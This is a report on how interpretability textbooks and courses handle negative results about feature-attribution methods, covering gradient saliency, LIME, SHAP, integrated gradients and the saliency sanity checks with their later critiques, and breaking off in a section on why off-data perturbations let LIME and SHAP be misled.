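# How interpretability textbooks absorb negative results on attribution methods

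## What do interpretability textbooks teach about feature attribution?

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score, which is meant to measure how much that feature contributed to the prediction. A feature can be a field in a loan application, a word in a comment or a pixel in a photograph. When the input is an image, the pixels' scores form a picture called a saliency map.

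People want such scores for models that nobody can understand by reading them. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, points out that a deep neural network reaches its output through a long computation on inputs that mean little individually, so anyone who wants to know what the network relies on has to analyze it after training. This analysis, called post-hoc explanation, leaves the trained model unchanged. University of Pennsylvania's *Explainability* (2024), a lecture from a course on trustworthy machine learning, starts with a classifier that seemed more likely to call an image malignant if there was a ruler in it. An attribution that gave the ruler a high score would have revealed the fault. American law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected, and Hall and Gill (2019), in *An Introduction to Machine Learning Interpretability*, suggest using attributions to generate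 those notices.

Feature attributions are hard to verify. In the chapter *Saliency Maps*, Molnar shows a photograph of a dog beside a copy of his own book, which a standard image network labels "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. Two gradient-based maps highlight the dog and some area around the book. Grad-CAM, a coarser method that works on the network's last convolutional layer, highlights only the book. Grad-CAM may be wrong, or the network may have used the book, and Molnar acknowledges that there is no ground truth to check against. Researchers have therefore had to look for indirect ways to detect incorrect attributions.

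### Gradients, LIME and SHAP

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced gradient saliency in 2014, and Molnar reduces it to three steps. Run the image through the network. Compute the derivative of the score for the class of interest with respect to every input pixel. Draw the result, either as absolute values or with positive and negative contributions shown separately. With S_c for the score of class c and x₀ for the image, the attribution is

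R(x₀) = ∂S_c/∂x, evaluated at x = x₀.

A large value means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. But this slope can be a misleading measure of importance. Molnar takes an example from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), a unit that outputs max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). Its output is 1 when both inputs are 0, and 0 when both are 1. In the second case, a small change to either input leaves the output at 0, so the gradient is zero and the map marks both inputs as unimportant, even though they switched the unit off.

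LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to the model's insides. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed it in 2016, and Gruber and Kopper, in *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, set it out as five steps:

1. Pick the instance to explain.
2. Generate a large set of altered data points.
3. Get the model's prediction for each of them.
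4. Weight them by how close they lie to the instance.
5. Fit a simple model, such as a linear regression with few terms, to the weighted points and their predictions.

The coefficients of the simple model are the attribution. In symbols,

explanation(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g),

where f is the original model, G the family of simple models, πₓ the weighting by closeness, L the misfit between g and f, and Ω a penalty on complexity. Molnar, in the chapter *LIME*, applies it to a spam filter that is 99% sure about the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". LIME deletes words at random, records how the filter's output changes, and ends up with the weight on "channel!". How close counts as close is for the user to decide. By default a line in the Python package decides it, setting the width of the neighbourhood at 0.75 times the square root of the number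 of columns. Molnar asks where the 0.75 comes from and has no answer.

SHAP is a family of methods that Lundberg and Lee put forward in 2017. It rests on Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a payout fairly among the players of a game. Molnar, in the chapter *SHAP*, adds that Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already suggested them for machine learning in 2011, without the idea becoming very popular. The features are the players and the prediction is the payout. Start with no feature revealed, reveal them one at a time, note how much the prediction moves at each step, and average over every possible order. For feature j out of p features this comes to

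φⱼ(x) = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over all subsets S that leave j out, and f(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S keep their actual values. The others take their values from a baseline, which is the reference input, or set of inputs, that serves as the attribution's zero point. For large p the number of orders explodes, so practical versions of SHAP sample them or use shortcuts that fit a particular type of model.

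LMU Munich's slides *SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanation)* work through a model that predicts bicycle rentals from three features. Its average prediction is 4,515 bicycles, and for one cold day it predicts 2,573. Temperature gets −1,654, windspeed −322 and humidity +34, which add up to the difference of −1,942. Completeness is the property that attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction on the baseline. Humidity's +34 combines effects that depend on the order in which features are revealed. Revealing humidity first raises the prediction by 120, and revealing it last lowers it by 50.

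Gradients can have completeness too, if one collects them along a path. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, takes the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and adds up the slopes on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Bau notes that the sum over all pixels is a line integral, so it equals f(x) − f(x′) by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

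### The same prediction, two attributions

These methods can give different attributions even for a function with only two inputs. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂. The prediction to explain is f(1, 1) = 1, and the baseline is (0, 0), where f = 0.

The gradient of f is (x₂, x₁), which at (1, 1) is (1, 1). These scores add up to 2, twice the prediction. They are correct as slopes, because a small increase in either input from (1, 1) raises the output by the same amount.

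Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be revealed. If x₁ is revealed first, the output stays at 0, since f(0, 0) = f(1, 0) = 0, so the contribution of x₁ is 0. Revealing x₂ then raises the output to 1, so the contribution of x₂ is 1. The other order swaps these contributions. The averages are (0.5, 0.5), which add up to the prediction, 1. Integrated gradients gives the same attributions because both slopes equal α at the point (α, α) on the path, and α averages 0.5 between 0 and 1.

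LIME can produce either pair. Switching each input on or off gives four points with outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1. A linear regression that weights the four equally has coefficients (0.5, 0.5) and an intercept of −0.25. If each point is instead weighted by the share of features left on, as in Molnar's spam example, the weights become 0, ½, ½ and 1, and the regression has coefficients (1, 1) and an intercept of −1. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the weights, which define the neighbourhood.

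The baseline matters just as much. With a baseline of (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the Shapley values are (0, 1), because x₁ is already at its final value and the change in output comes entirely from x₂.

Completeness fixes the total of the attributions but not how it is split. The pair (0.5, 0.5) isn't right just because it adds up, since (0.9, 0.1) does too. A further axiom, symmetry, rules out the second pair because features that contribute alike must get equal shares. Hall and Gill describe Shapley explanations as "accurate, local contributions of input variables". That is a fair description of the total, but calling the split accurate means little until somebody says what question it should answer.

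### What counts as a negative result

A negative result is an experiment or proof showing that a method doesn't do something its users or inventors thought it did. Many complaints about attribution methods don't show this. Bau warns that Shapley values involve a combinatorial explosion and suit models with few variables, but that concerns how much computation they take. Slides from Harvard's CS 288 course call gradient maps "noisy and uninterpretable" and immediately introduce SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image. That complaint is about how the maps look, and a clean map could still have nothing to do with the model.

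Four groups of results matter most for the comparison of textbooks.

- The sanity checks of 2018, by Adebayo and colleagues, found that some saliency maps hardly change when one randomises the network's weights.
- In work first public in 2019, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a developer can hide a model's bias from both methods.
- The disagreement problem, which researchers documented in 2022, is that different explainers give conflicting attributions for the same prediction of the same model.
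- The impossibility theorems, also of 2022, prove that for some questions about a model's behaviour attributions with completeness can be no better than guessing.

Other findings also meet the definition. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola showed in 2018 that LIME can explain two nearly identical points very differently, and textbooks often include this result in the same paragraphs.

### The teaching texts

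Each text on the list teaches at least one of the methods above and has at least its outline freely available on the web. This is a convenience sample. It favours English and free material, and it omits courses that keep their slides behind a university login.

The other textbooks rely on Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, which he began as a side project while working as a statistician in clinical research because he could find only scattered papers and blog posts on the subject. LIME, Shapley values, SHAP and saliency maps each have a chapter. The chapters on LIME and saliency maps both explain the method, then give examples and cover its strengths, limitations and software. A new negative result can therefore be added under "Limitations" without changing the rest of the chapter.

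Hall and Gill go further in the same direction in a short O'Reilly report produced with the software company H2O.ai. They describe each technique on a card with fixed fields, such as description, suggested usage and suitable complexity. In the last field, on trust, they write nearly the same thing for LIME and Shapley values, that the explanation builds trust when the important variables fit domain knowledge and reasonable expectations. This is a weak criterion, because an attribution can match an expert's expectations and still misrepresent the model. But Hall and Gill also tell readers to prefer directly interpretable models when the stakes are high, and they include a separate section on limitations and precautions.

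The two longer books for practitioners teach through projects. Masís (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning with Python*, uses LIME and SHAP to explain chocolate-bar ratings, and saliency maps, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients to explain a garbage classifier. His chapter "Interpretation Challenges" covers, by his own summary, the limitations of traditional interpretation methods. Thampi, in *Interpretable AI* (Manning), uses medical examples and has one chapter on LIME, SHAP and the rule-based method anchors, and another on saliency mapping that ends with the question of which attribution method to use. The first, "Model-agnostic methods", is described as covering the strengths and weaknesses of all three methods.

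University authors have somewhat different aims. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) grew out of a Tübingen course and is meant to prepare readers to assess research critically and eventually do their own. It spends about 47 pages on methods for attributing a prediction to its input features and about 11 on evaluating explanation methods. Page counts are a crude measure, but few of the other texts have a section on evaluation at all. Bau's notes are part of *The Structure and Interpretation of Deep Networks*, a class handbook on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. His students cover saliency early, then move on to other topics. The notes give SHAP and LIME a paragraph each and include a section of critiques before they discuss Grad-CAM.

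Two texts come from LMU Munich. One is the free lecture course *Interpretable Machine Learning (IML)*, which has seven chapters, including one on Shapley values and SHAP and one on LIME, but none on saliency maps. The other is a book that master's students of statistics wrote in a seminar in the summer of 2019. Molnar, who helped run the seminar, recalls that the supervisors gave the students challenges instead of papers, and that each challenge was to investigate one limitation of an interpretation method. The methods they investigated include LIME but not SHAP or saliency maps.

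| Text | Version | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|
| Molnar | Third edition, updated March 2025, 364 pages | Practitioners; also students, teachers and researchers |
| Masís | First edition March 2021, 736 pages; second edition October 2023, 606 pages | Data scientists, developers and data stewards who know Python |
| Hall and Gill | First edition April 2018; second edition August 2019 | Applied practitioners, especially in regulated industries |
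| Thampi | July 2022 | Data scientists and engineers who know Python |
| Mucsányi and colleagues | October 2023 | Students with calculus, statistics and PyTorch |
| LMU Munich, lectures | Living web course; suggested citation dated 2025 | Self-taught and enrolled students with some machine learning |
| LMU Munich, student book | From a seminar of summer 2019 | Readers interested in where the methods fail |
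| Bau | Notes of 10 September 2024 | Students of his class |

Silva (2025) teaches LIME and SHAP at New York University in *Black-box Model Interpretation*, using the bicycle data from Molnar's book. The University of Tübingen's *Seminar Explainable Machine Learning* covered both methods in one lecture in 2024, and a seminar announced by Saarland University for 2026/27 still includes post-hoc explanation. An earlier MIT CSAIL class on deep networks lists four names for its opening session, including Bau and Julius Adebayo, first author of the sanity-check paper.

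These texts are not fully independent of one another. Molnar wrote the most widely used book and supervised Gruber and Kopper's LIME chapter in the student book. He has also published with Giuseppe Casalicchio and Bernd Bischl, who are listed first on the LMU lectures. Gunnar König, who lectured in the Tübingen seminar, is also listed in the suggested citation for the LMU lectures (Casalicchio, Bischl and colleagues, 2025, *Lecture Materials on Interpretable Machine Learning*). When two of these sources treat a result the same way, they may be reflecting the habits of a single group.

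### Five grades of treatment

A text can mention a result in a footnote, rebuild a chapter around it, or do something in between. To compare texts, this report uses the grades below. Each grade applies to one result in one edition of one text.

- Absent: the text covers the method and came out after the result, but makes no mention of it.
- Cited: a reference to the paper appears, without what the paper found.
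- Caveat: the result stands among the method's limitations, and the rest of the chapter is as it would have been without it.
- Taught test: the result has become a procedure that the reader learns to carry out, such as randomising a network's weights and checking that the saliency map changes.
- Central lesson: the result determines how the chapter or course is organised, or which methods it recommends.

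The grades are this report's own, and somebody else might reasonably draw the lines in other places. Molnar's treatment of the manipulation of LIME is clearly a caveat, with two sentences near the end of a list of limitations. The Munich student book is clearly a central lesson, since every project in it started from a failure. LMU Munich's *LIME Pitfalls* unit is harder to grade. The lecturers explain the same manipulation step by step, with a worked example about loans and gender. That is much more than a mention, but it gives students no check they could run on a suspicious model. Borderline cases like this one receive the lower grade.

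A textbook can be said to omit a negative result only if the result was public before the book came out. Hall and Gill's second edition appeared in August 2019, before the work on fooling LIME and SHAP was public, so the lack of that work in the book isn't evidence of how textbooks treat negative results. A table of contents can show that a book has a chapter on LIME, but finding out what the chapter leaves out requires reading it.

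## What did the saliency sanity checks show, and how are they taught?

Anyone who has a network can test whether a saliency map depends on it, even though nobody has a correct map to compare it with. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) describe two such tests. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and the other trains a network of the same design on data with shuffled labels. If a method produces nearly the same map for the original network and the altered one, the map can't reflect what the original network learned and won't help anyone find faults in that network, however good it looks.

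Before "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", visual appeal often guided the design of saliency methods. Guided backpropagation, for instance, produces more attractive maps than the plain gradient. It computes the gradient but sets negative entries to zero whenever the signal passes backwards through a ReLU, a unit that outputs max(0, z). The paper also tested guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, and gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. The other main methods it tested were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM.

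### Replacing the weights

The main version of the weight test, cascading randomisation, works downwards from the output:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Give the top layer new random weights and leave the rest alone.
3. Compute the map again and measure how similar it is to the first one.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and repeat until the whole network is random.

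The largest network tested in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" was Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, whose weights were randomised in 17 stages. The paper applied the same test to a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). Before randomisation, these two networks had test accuracies of 99.2% and 98.7% respectively on the digits. A second version of the test randomised one layer at a time while the others kept their learned weights, and it gave similar results.

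"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" measures the similarity between two maps in four ways. The first two use Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks each map's pixels by score and compares the rankings. One keeps the signs of the scores, and the other uses absolute values, so a strongly negative pixel counts as much as a strongly positive one. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch. The fourth correlates histograms of gradients, which record the direction of local edges. To show what a low value looks like, the paper also compares the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with pure noise, and all four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

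Randomisation clearly changed the maps of the plain gradient and of Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues found "no change regardless of model degradation" for guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, on every network and data set. The most worrying example, in their appendix, is an Inception v4 network that estimates children's age from skeletal X-rays. After they randomised the whole network, its guided backpropagation maps were virtually indistinguishable from the originals. A doctor who relied on these maps would see nearly the same map from a trained network as from a randomised one.

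Integrated gradients and gradient times input fell between passing and failing. In the main illustration, a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape is still visible in both maps after several stages of randomization. Much of the map also survived as measured by the rank correlation of absolute values, the SSIM and the edge histograms. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, so whether these two methods pass depends on whether the sign counts. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* accordingly names only the gradient and Grad-CAM as passing, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also counts two full passes.

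### Shuffling the labels

The second test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares maps of the same test images from a network trained on the true labels and one trained on randomly permuted labels. Each network given permuted labels was trained until its predictions matched more than 95% of them. It could do this only by memorising the training set, and it did no better than chance on new images. In the paper's medical example, if the explanation of a CT scan stays the same when diagnoses are assigned at random, it never explained anything about the link between the scan and the diagnosis.

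| Method | After randomising weights | After shuffling labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Outline stays, signs are scrambled | Outline stays, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but most of the digit still gets positive scores |
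| Guided Grad-CAM | No change | Fails |

The third row matters most for practice. An analyst could easily mistake the integrated-gradients map from the network that memorised its labels for a real explanation, because the digit is clearly visible in it.

### Why the outline survives

A four-pixel image is enough to show where the outline comes from. Let the input be (0, 0, 5, 0), and let the model be linear with weights (2, −1, 0.5, 3). The gradient of a linear model is its weights, so gradient times input is

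(0 × 2, 0 × −1, 5 × 0.5, 0 × 3) = (0, 0, 2.5, 0).

If we replace the weights with random ones, (−1, 4, −0.8, 0.2), the new map is (0, 0, −4, 0). Both maps mark only the third pixel, and so would the map for any weights whose third entry isn't zero. The black pixels have value zero, so multiplying them by the weights always gives zero.

The example also reproduces the conflicting results from the similarity measures. The two product maps rank the pixels identically by absolute value, so their rank correlation is 1. When signs are included, the third pixel moves from the highest score to the lowest, and the correlation is −1. The plain gradient maps, which are the two sets of weights, have a rank correlation of −0.4 either way. Viewers would call the product maps the same if they judged by brightness, but opposites if they judged by colour, with red for positive and blue for negative.

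Adebayo and colleagues ran the same experiment on real images. They kept the input fixed, multiplied it by random vectors instead of the gradient, and found that the structure of the input dominated the result, especially when most of the input was zero. MNIST is the extreme case because its background is black. Integrated gradients has the same problem because it also multiplies by the input, or more exactly by the input minus the baseline.

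Multiplication by the input can't be the whole story, since guided backpropagation doesn't do it. Part of the rest lies in convolution. The authors analysed a network with a single 3 × 3 filter w, a ReLU at each position, and a sum over all positions as its output. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is then

Σₖ Σₗ a(i+k, j+l) × w(k, l), with k and l running from −1 to 1,

where a is 1 if the ReLU at that position is active and 0 if it isn't. The gradient at a pixel therefore depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In a uniform region the pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern differs, and the edge shows up in the map. No training is needed for this, and random filters will do.

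Some saliency methods behave like edge detectors, old image-processing tools that mark sharp transitions without using a model or training data. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares an edge detector's output with saliency maps for three photographs and reports a striking resemblance. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to the edge detector's output by SSIM, and these methods also hardly reacted to randomisation. An object's edges often coincide with what a person expects a classifier to use, so a viewer risks confirming that belief with a picture that has nothing to do with the classifier.

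### Did the choice of images decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but they object to the images used to test this. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a trained network ought to respond to the digit, and a random one may well do so too. The two networks' maps could then be similar and both be right, in which case the similarity would be no evidence against the method. ImageNet photographs, which tend to show one centred object, may have a milder form of the same problem.

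In causal terms, the task is a confounder. It determines what the trained network learns and also which images the maps are computed on. The standard remedy is to compare the maps separately for each task and then average:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(T = t | X = x).

Here S(x; Mₜ) is the saliency map that a network trained on task t gives for image x, M′ is the random network, and the last factor is the probability that the image belongs to task t. The 2018 test amounts to keeping only natural tasks in the sum. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial tasks, for which they knew what part of the image a trained network would have to use.

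The first experiment deleted the bottom half of each digit with probability ½ and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves. The network's guided backpropagation map for a whole digit differed visibly from the random network's. The second experiment added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another the digit, both with 99% accuracy, and the maps highlighted whichever object decided the label. The third experiment placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one determining the label. The trained network's map covered only the espresso, while the random network's covered both. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation did equally well in all three experiments.

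These experiments refute the strongest reading of the 2018 results, that guided backpropagation ignores the network altogether. They are less helpful to someone who wants to use the method to debug an ImageNet classifier, because on that task it produces the same picture for a network that has learned nothing. The evidence also consists mainly of example maps for two methods, and concerns only the weight test. Adding tasks to the sum makes the test easier to pass, since a change on one artificial task is enough. Yona and Greenfeld themselves say the condition may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

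But their argument creates a problem for the methods that passed. If the right map of a digit is the same for both networks, then the plain gradient, which changed, must have been wrong about at least one of them, and it passed the test because of that error.

Other experiments confirm that the outcome of these checks depends on more than the method. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that every method they tried that leaves gradients unmodified during the backward pass was sensitive to the weights. This suggests that guided backpropagation is insensitive because of its special rule for modifying gradients. They also found that the same method can perform very differently when the model and task change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests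 from classifiers to networks that locate objects in a picture, and the explanations for one detector, EfficientDet-D0, passed.

### What counts as a change?

The more technical objection concerns the measurement. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that the best way to score well on the weight test is to produce noise. For patches A and B of two maps, the SSIM is

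[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)],

where the μ are means, the σ² variances, σ_AB is the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If one map is random noise, the covariance is zero and the second factor shrinks to C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂). With variances of 0.05 and C₂ = 0.0009, that is about 0.009, an excellent score for a map without any information in it. Rank correlation has the same weakness. Gradients in deep ReLU networks have statistics that resemble noise, so the plain gradient starts with an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

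They also argue that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when the top layers are randomised. Cascading randomisation starts at the top, while the layers below still work as before. If those lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above can't make the output depend on the lake, so a correct explanation must give it a low score both before and after. Binder and colleagues saw this in VGG-16, an older image network, when they randomised everything above its twelfth layer. The maps still marked faces and the outline of a fish as relevant, but not water, grass or skin.

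Strong activations also tend to remain dominant after randomisation. A theorem in the same work gives the probability that a group of weakly active units outweighs a group of strongly active ones after random weights have been drawn for both. If the groups are equally large and the strong activations are at least ten times the weak ones, this probability is about 3%. Networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, preserve even more. Randomising one convolution near the output of ResNet-34 left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones. The network had barely changed, so there was no reason to expect its explanation to change.

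They began looking for these causes because two kinds of test gave conflicting results. An occlusion test involves covering the highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred patches and measuring how quickly the network's confidence falls. On this test, guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score backwards through the layers, did clearly better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. On the weight test, the order was reversed.

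Occlusion is an unreliable way to judge saliency methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested occlusion measures on a convolutional network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They removed pixels in order of relevance, replacing them with either the average colour of the data or random colours. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, gradient times input ranked highest with the average colour, and SHAP ranked highest with random colours. When they removed the least relevant first, the ranking reversed, and an edge detector was among the top methods. An edge detector's output does not depend on the network, so this measure rewarded the flaw that the sanity checks are meant to catch.

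Tomsett and colleagues also used Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, to test whether a measure ranks the methods in the same order from image to image. Researchers often treat anything under 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value here was 0.48. Tomsett and colleagues stress that their results come from one network and one data set and only illustrate what can go wrong. Even so, the conflict that Binder and colleagues observed doesn't prove that guided backpropagation is the more faithful method. Binder and colleagues' point about noise follows from the formula, so it doesn't depend on the occlusion results.

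Binder and colleagues also object to how the original checks treated signs. Sundararajan and Taly showed in 2018 that integrated gradients passes cascading randomisation when one compares signed scores, and much of the evidence against it came from absolute scores. Binder and colleagues advise keeping the test as a yes-or-no question and no longer ranking methods by it. In the preprint, they wrote that people "often" overestimate the test and treat it as the sole criterion, but they softened this in the version published in 2023, writing that it "can be overinterpreted" as a primary criterion.

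Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair it. One of their two versions averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of the noise that flatters gradients. The gradient methods duly did worse, and the largest gap between methods narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16. The other version gives up on similarity. It measures how much the complexity of the map, ξ, rises when one randomises the entire network:

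q = (ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained).

Complexity is the entropy of a histogram of the attribution scores. A network that has learned nothing should yield a disordered map, so a faithful method should have a high q. Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad on this measure, contrary to the 2018 recommendation. But the measure also gave some odd results. In some settings, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below a purely random attribution that was included as a floor.

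They conclude that all the methods they tested, including guided backpropagation, pass the yes-or-no test, because every map changed to some degree. This reveals a gap in the advice from Binder and colleagues, since the test excludes almost nothing if any change counts as a pass. Adebayo and colleagues had asked for a substantial change but never said how large it had to be.

### Does the test still stand?

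Researchers still use the weight randomisation test, with more care than before. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a standard measure of fidelity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes both sanity checks in a mathematical taxonomy and calls them necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still not help with the user's task.

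How much a map should change when the weights are randomised is an open question, and several recent experiments bear on it. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of the Earth system with integrated gradients, randomised all the weights with five different seeds. The trained model's maps resembled the random models' maps less than the random models' maps resembled one another. Comparing the random models with each other requires a few extra runs, but it provides a baseline that the original test lacked. The objection about intact lower layers doesn't apply here, because every layer was randomised.

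Whether a method passes the sanity check can still depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a network that produces an explanation along with its prediction. After full randomisation, the rank correlation between the old and new explanations was negative, and the overlap between their top tenths of image patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Their cosine similarity was 0.963, which would suggest a clear failure, but this means little because cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth maps without negative values.

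A method that passed the 2018 checks will not necessarily pass them on other networks. SmoothGrad's maps changed under randomisation in the original experiments. *FedXCrop* (2026), on recognising crop diseases from photographs, reports that SmoothGrad's maps kept a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals after the researchers randomised the classifier, and 0.81 after they also randomised the last feature block. The correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when they randomised deeper layers. Grad-CAM's was already down to 0.39 after the first step. The researchers call SmoothGrad's result a partial failure and warn readers not to put much weight on its better score for locating lesions. Some of the persistence may be legitimate by Binder and colleagues' argument, because the lower layers kept their trained weights. But Grad-CAM's correlations were much lower on the same network with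 the same layers intact.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) mentions the published shortcomings and describes the test as a complementary diagnostic. It still describes the setting with the lowest similarity as performing "best", which is the kind of ranking the critics warned against.

Even the critics accept the principle that a map can't help to debug a network if it stays the same when the network loses everything it learned. But the ranking of methods based on these checks hasn't held up. A method can pass because of noise, or fail because of the task or because some layers weren't randomised, and either result holds only for that method on the particular network tested.

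### In textbooks and lectures

It is more useful to teach the sanity-check procedure, and what passing it does and doesn't establish, than a ranking of methods. A ranking is easier to teach because its advice is short and simple: "use Grad-CAM, avoid guided backpropagation."

Mucsányi and colleagues come close to that. They give the sanity checks a subsection, 3.7.5, which explains both cascading and label randomisation and the result that a sound method should produce in each. They then discuss the example images of a bird. The gradient map changes a lot, so it passes. SmoothGrad's map also passes, although they note that it ends up as a noisy edge detector instead of complete noise. With gradient times input, the bird's outline never disappears. They present the check as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy, which is the reading that Binder and colleagues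 leave intact. A reader could use this subsection to repeat the exercise on their own network, so its grade is "taught test".

Two details need correcting in light of the replies. Judging the bird by its outline ignores the sign of the scores, and when the sign is kept, the gradient-times-input map stops resembling the original almost at once. The account of label randomisation is also too strict. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* asked only that the maps from networks trained on true and random labels should differ. Mucsányi and colleagues require that the network trained on random labels should not yield maps that highlight the parts relevant to the original task, because it shouldn't have learned anything meaningful. But such a network has memorised its training images, and it must use the digit to tell one handwritten digit from another, so a map that marks the digit may be correct. Yona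 and Greenfeld raised this objection about random weights, and it applies to random labels too.

The University of Cambridge master's course *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) teaches the gradient method separately from the negative result. The second lecture introduces the plain gradient as a debugging tool, using the example of a classifier that had picked up on a manufacturing artefact in X-ray images. It lists two problems, saturated ReLUs and noisy maps, and offers SmoothGrad as the remedy for the noise, with the comment "This is improvement!" under the clearer pictures. The lecture doesn't mention sanity checks, although debugging is the use for which they matter.

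The sanity checks come up afterwards, in a student presentation the lecturers assigned on the 2018 paper. The student's slides, University of Cambridge's *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, cover both tests, the order of randomisation and all four similarity measures. The student describes the paper as highly quantitative and easy to replicate, but criticises it for dealing only with images and few architectures. Those complaints are fair, but the slides omit the criticisms that had already changed how specialists read the test. They mention neither the work of Yona and Greenfeld, which was more than three years old by early 2025, nor that of Binder and colleagues, which was more than two years old.

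This case falls between two grades and gets the lower one, caveat. The class saw the procedure in detail, which is more than a mention, but the slides don't ask students to run the test, and the saliency lecture would have been the same without the result. According to the 2026–27 course page, students are expected to "implement and evaluate" saliency methods, including SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, so the practical part could include the checks.

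Bau's notes cover Grad-CAM after the critiques, which may reflect the sanity check results, since Grad-CAM is one of the two methods that passed. The 2018 results are also directly relevant to the question that ends Thampi's saliency chapter, but the outline alone is not enough to grade the chapter.

The most useful comparison is a University of Washington lecture from outside the main list of texts. Lee (2022), one of the two inventors of SHAP, opens a session on evaluating explanations with the sanity checks, before covering comparisons with known answers and tests that remove features. Lee also teaches the checks as a test, recommending them as a simple first step that can rule out flawed methods before anyone invests more time. The same slide lists two drawbacks: the checks are often not quantitative, which is the opposite of the Cambridge student's verdict, and they provide little information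 about whether an explanation is correct.

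## Why can LIME and SHAP be misled, and how do textbooks present this?

LIME and SHAP keep the model fixed, change the input many times, and compute their scores from the resulting predictions, whereas the sanity checks change the model and keep the input fixed. Many of the changed inputs are unlike anything in the data. For example, a table of census records may have one column for marital status and another for a person's role in the household. Varying the two columns separately will soon produce a record of a husband who has never married. The model's prediction for that record counts towards the explanation, even though no such person will turn up in practice.

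Training fits a model to real cases and neither rewards nor penalises its treatment of impossible ones, so what it does with such inputs is largely accidental. LIME and SHAP explanations can therefore reflect behaviour that never occurs in use.

### Two models that agree on every real case

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal, and the data contains (0, 0) and (1, 1) equally often. The models f = x₁ and g = x₂ both predict 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1), so nobody could distinguish them by their predictions on this data.

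The Shapley values at (1, 1) require an average prediction for each set of features that keep their actual values. Independent sampling, the usual method, fills in the remaining features with values from the data, regardless of the values already fixed. When only x₂ is fixed at 1, half of the filled-in cases are (1, 1) and half are (0, 1), which never occurs. The average prediction of f is then 0.5, the same as with nothing fixed, so x₂ contributes nothing. Fixing x₁ raises the average from 0.5 to 1, whether or not x₂ is already fixed. The attributions are (0.5, 0) for f and, by the same reasoning, (0, 0.5) for g.

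LIME also distinguishes the two models. If it varies each feature independently, its linear fit reproduces each formula exactly, with coefficients (1, 0) for f and (0, 1) for g.

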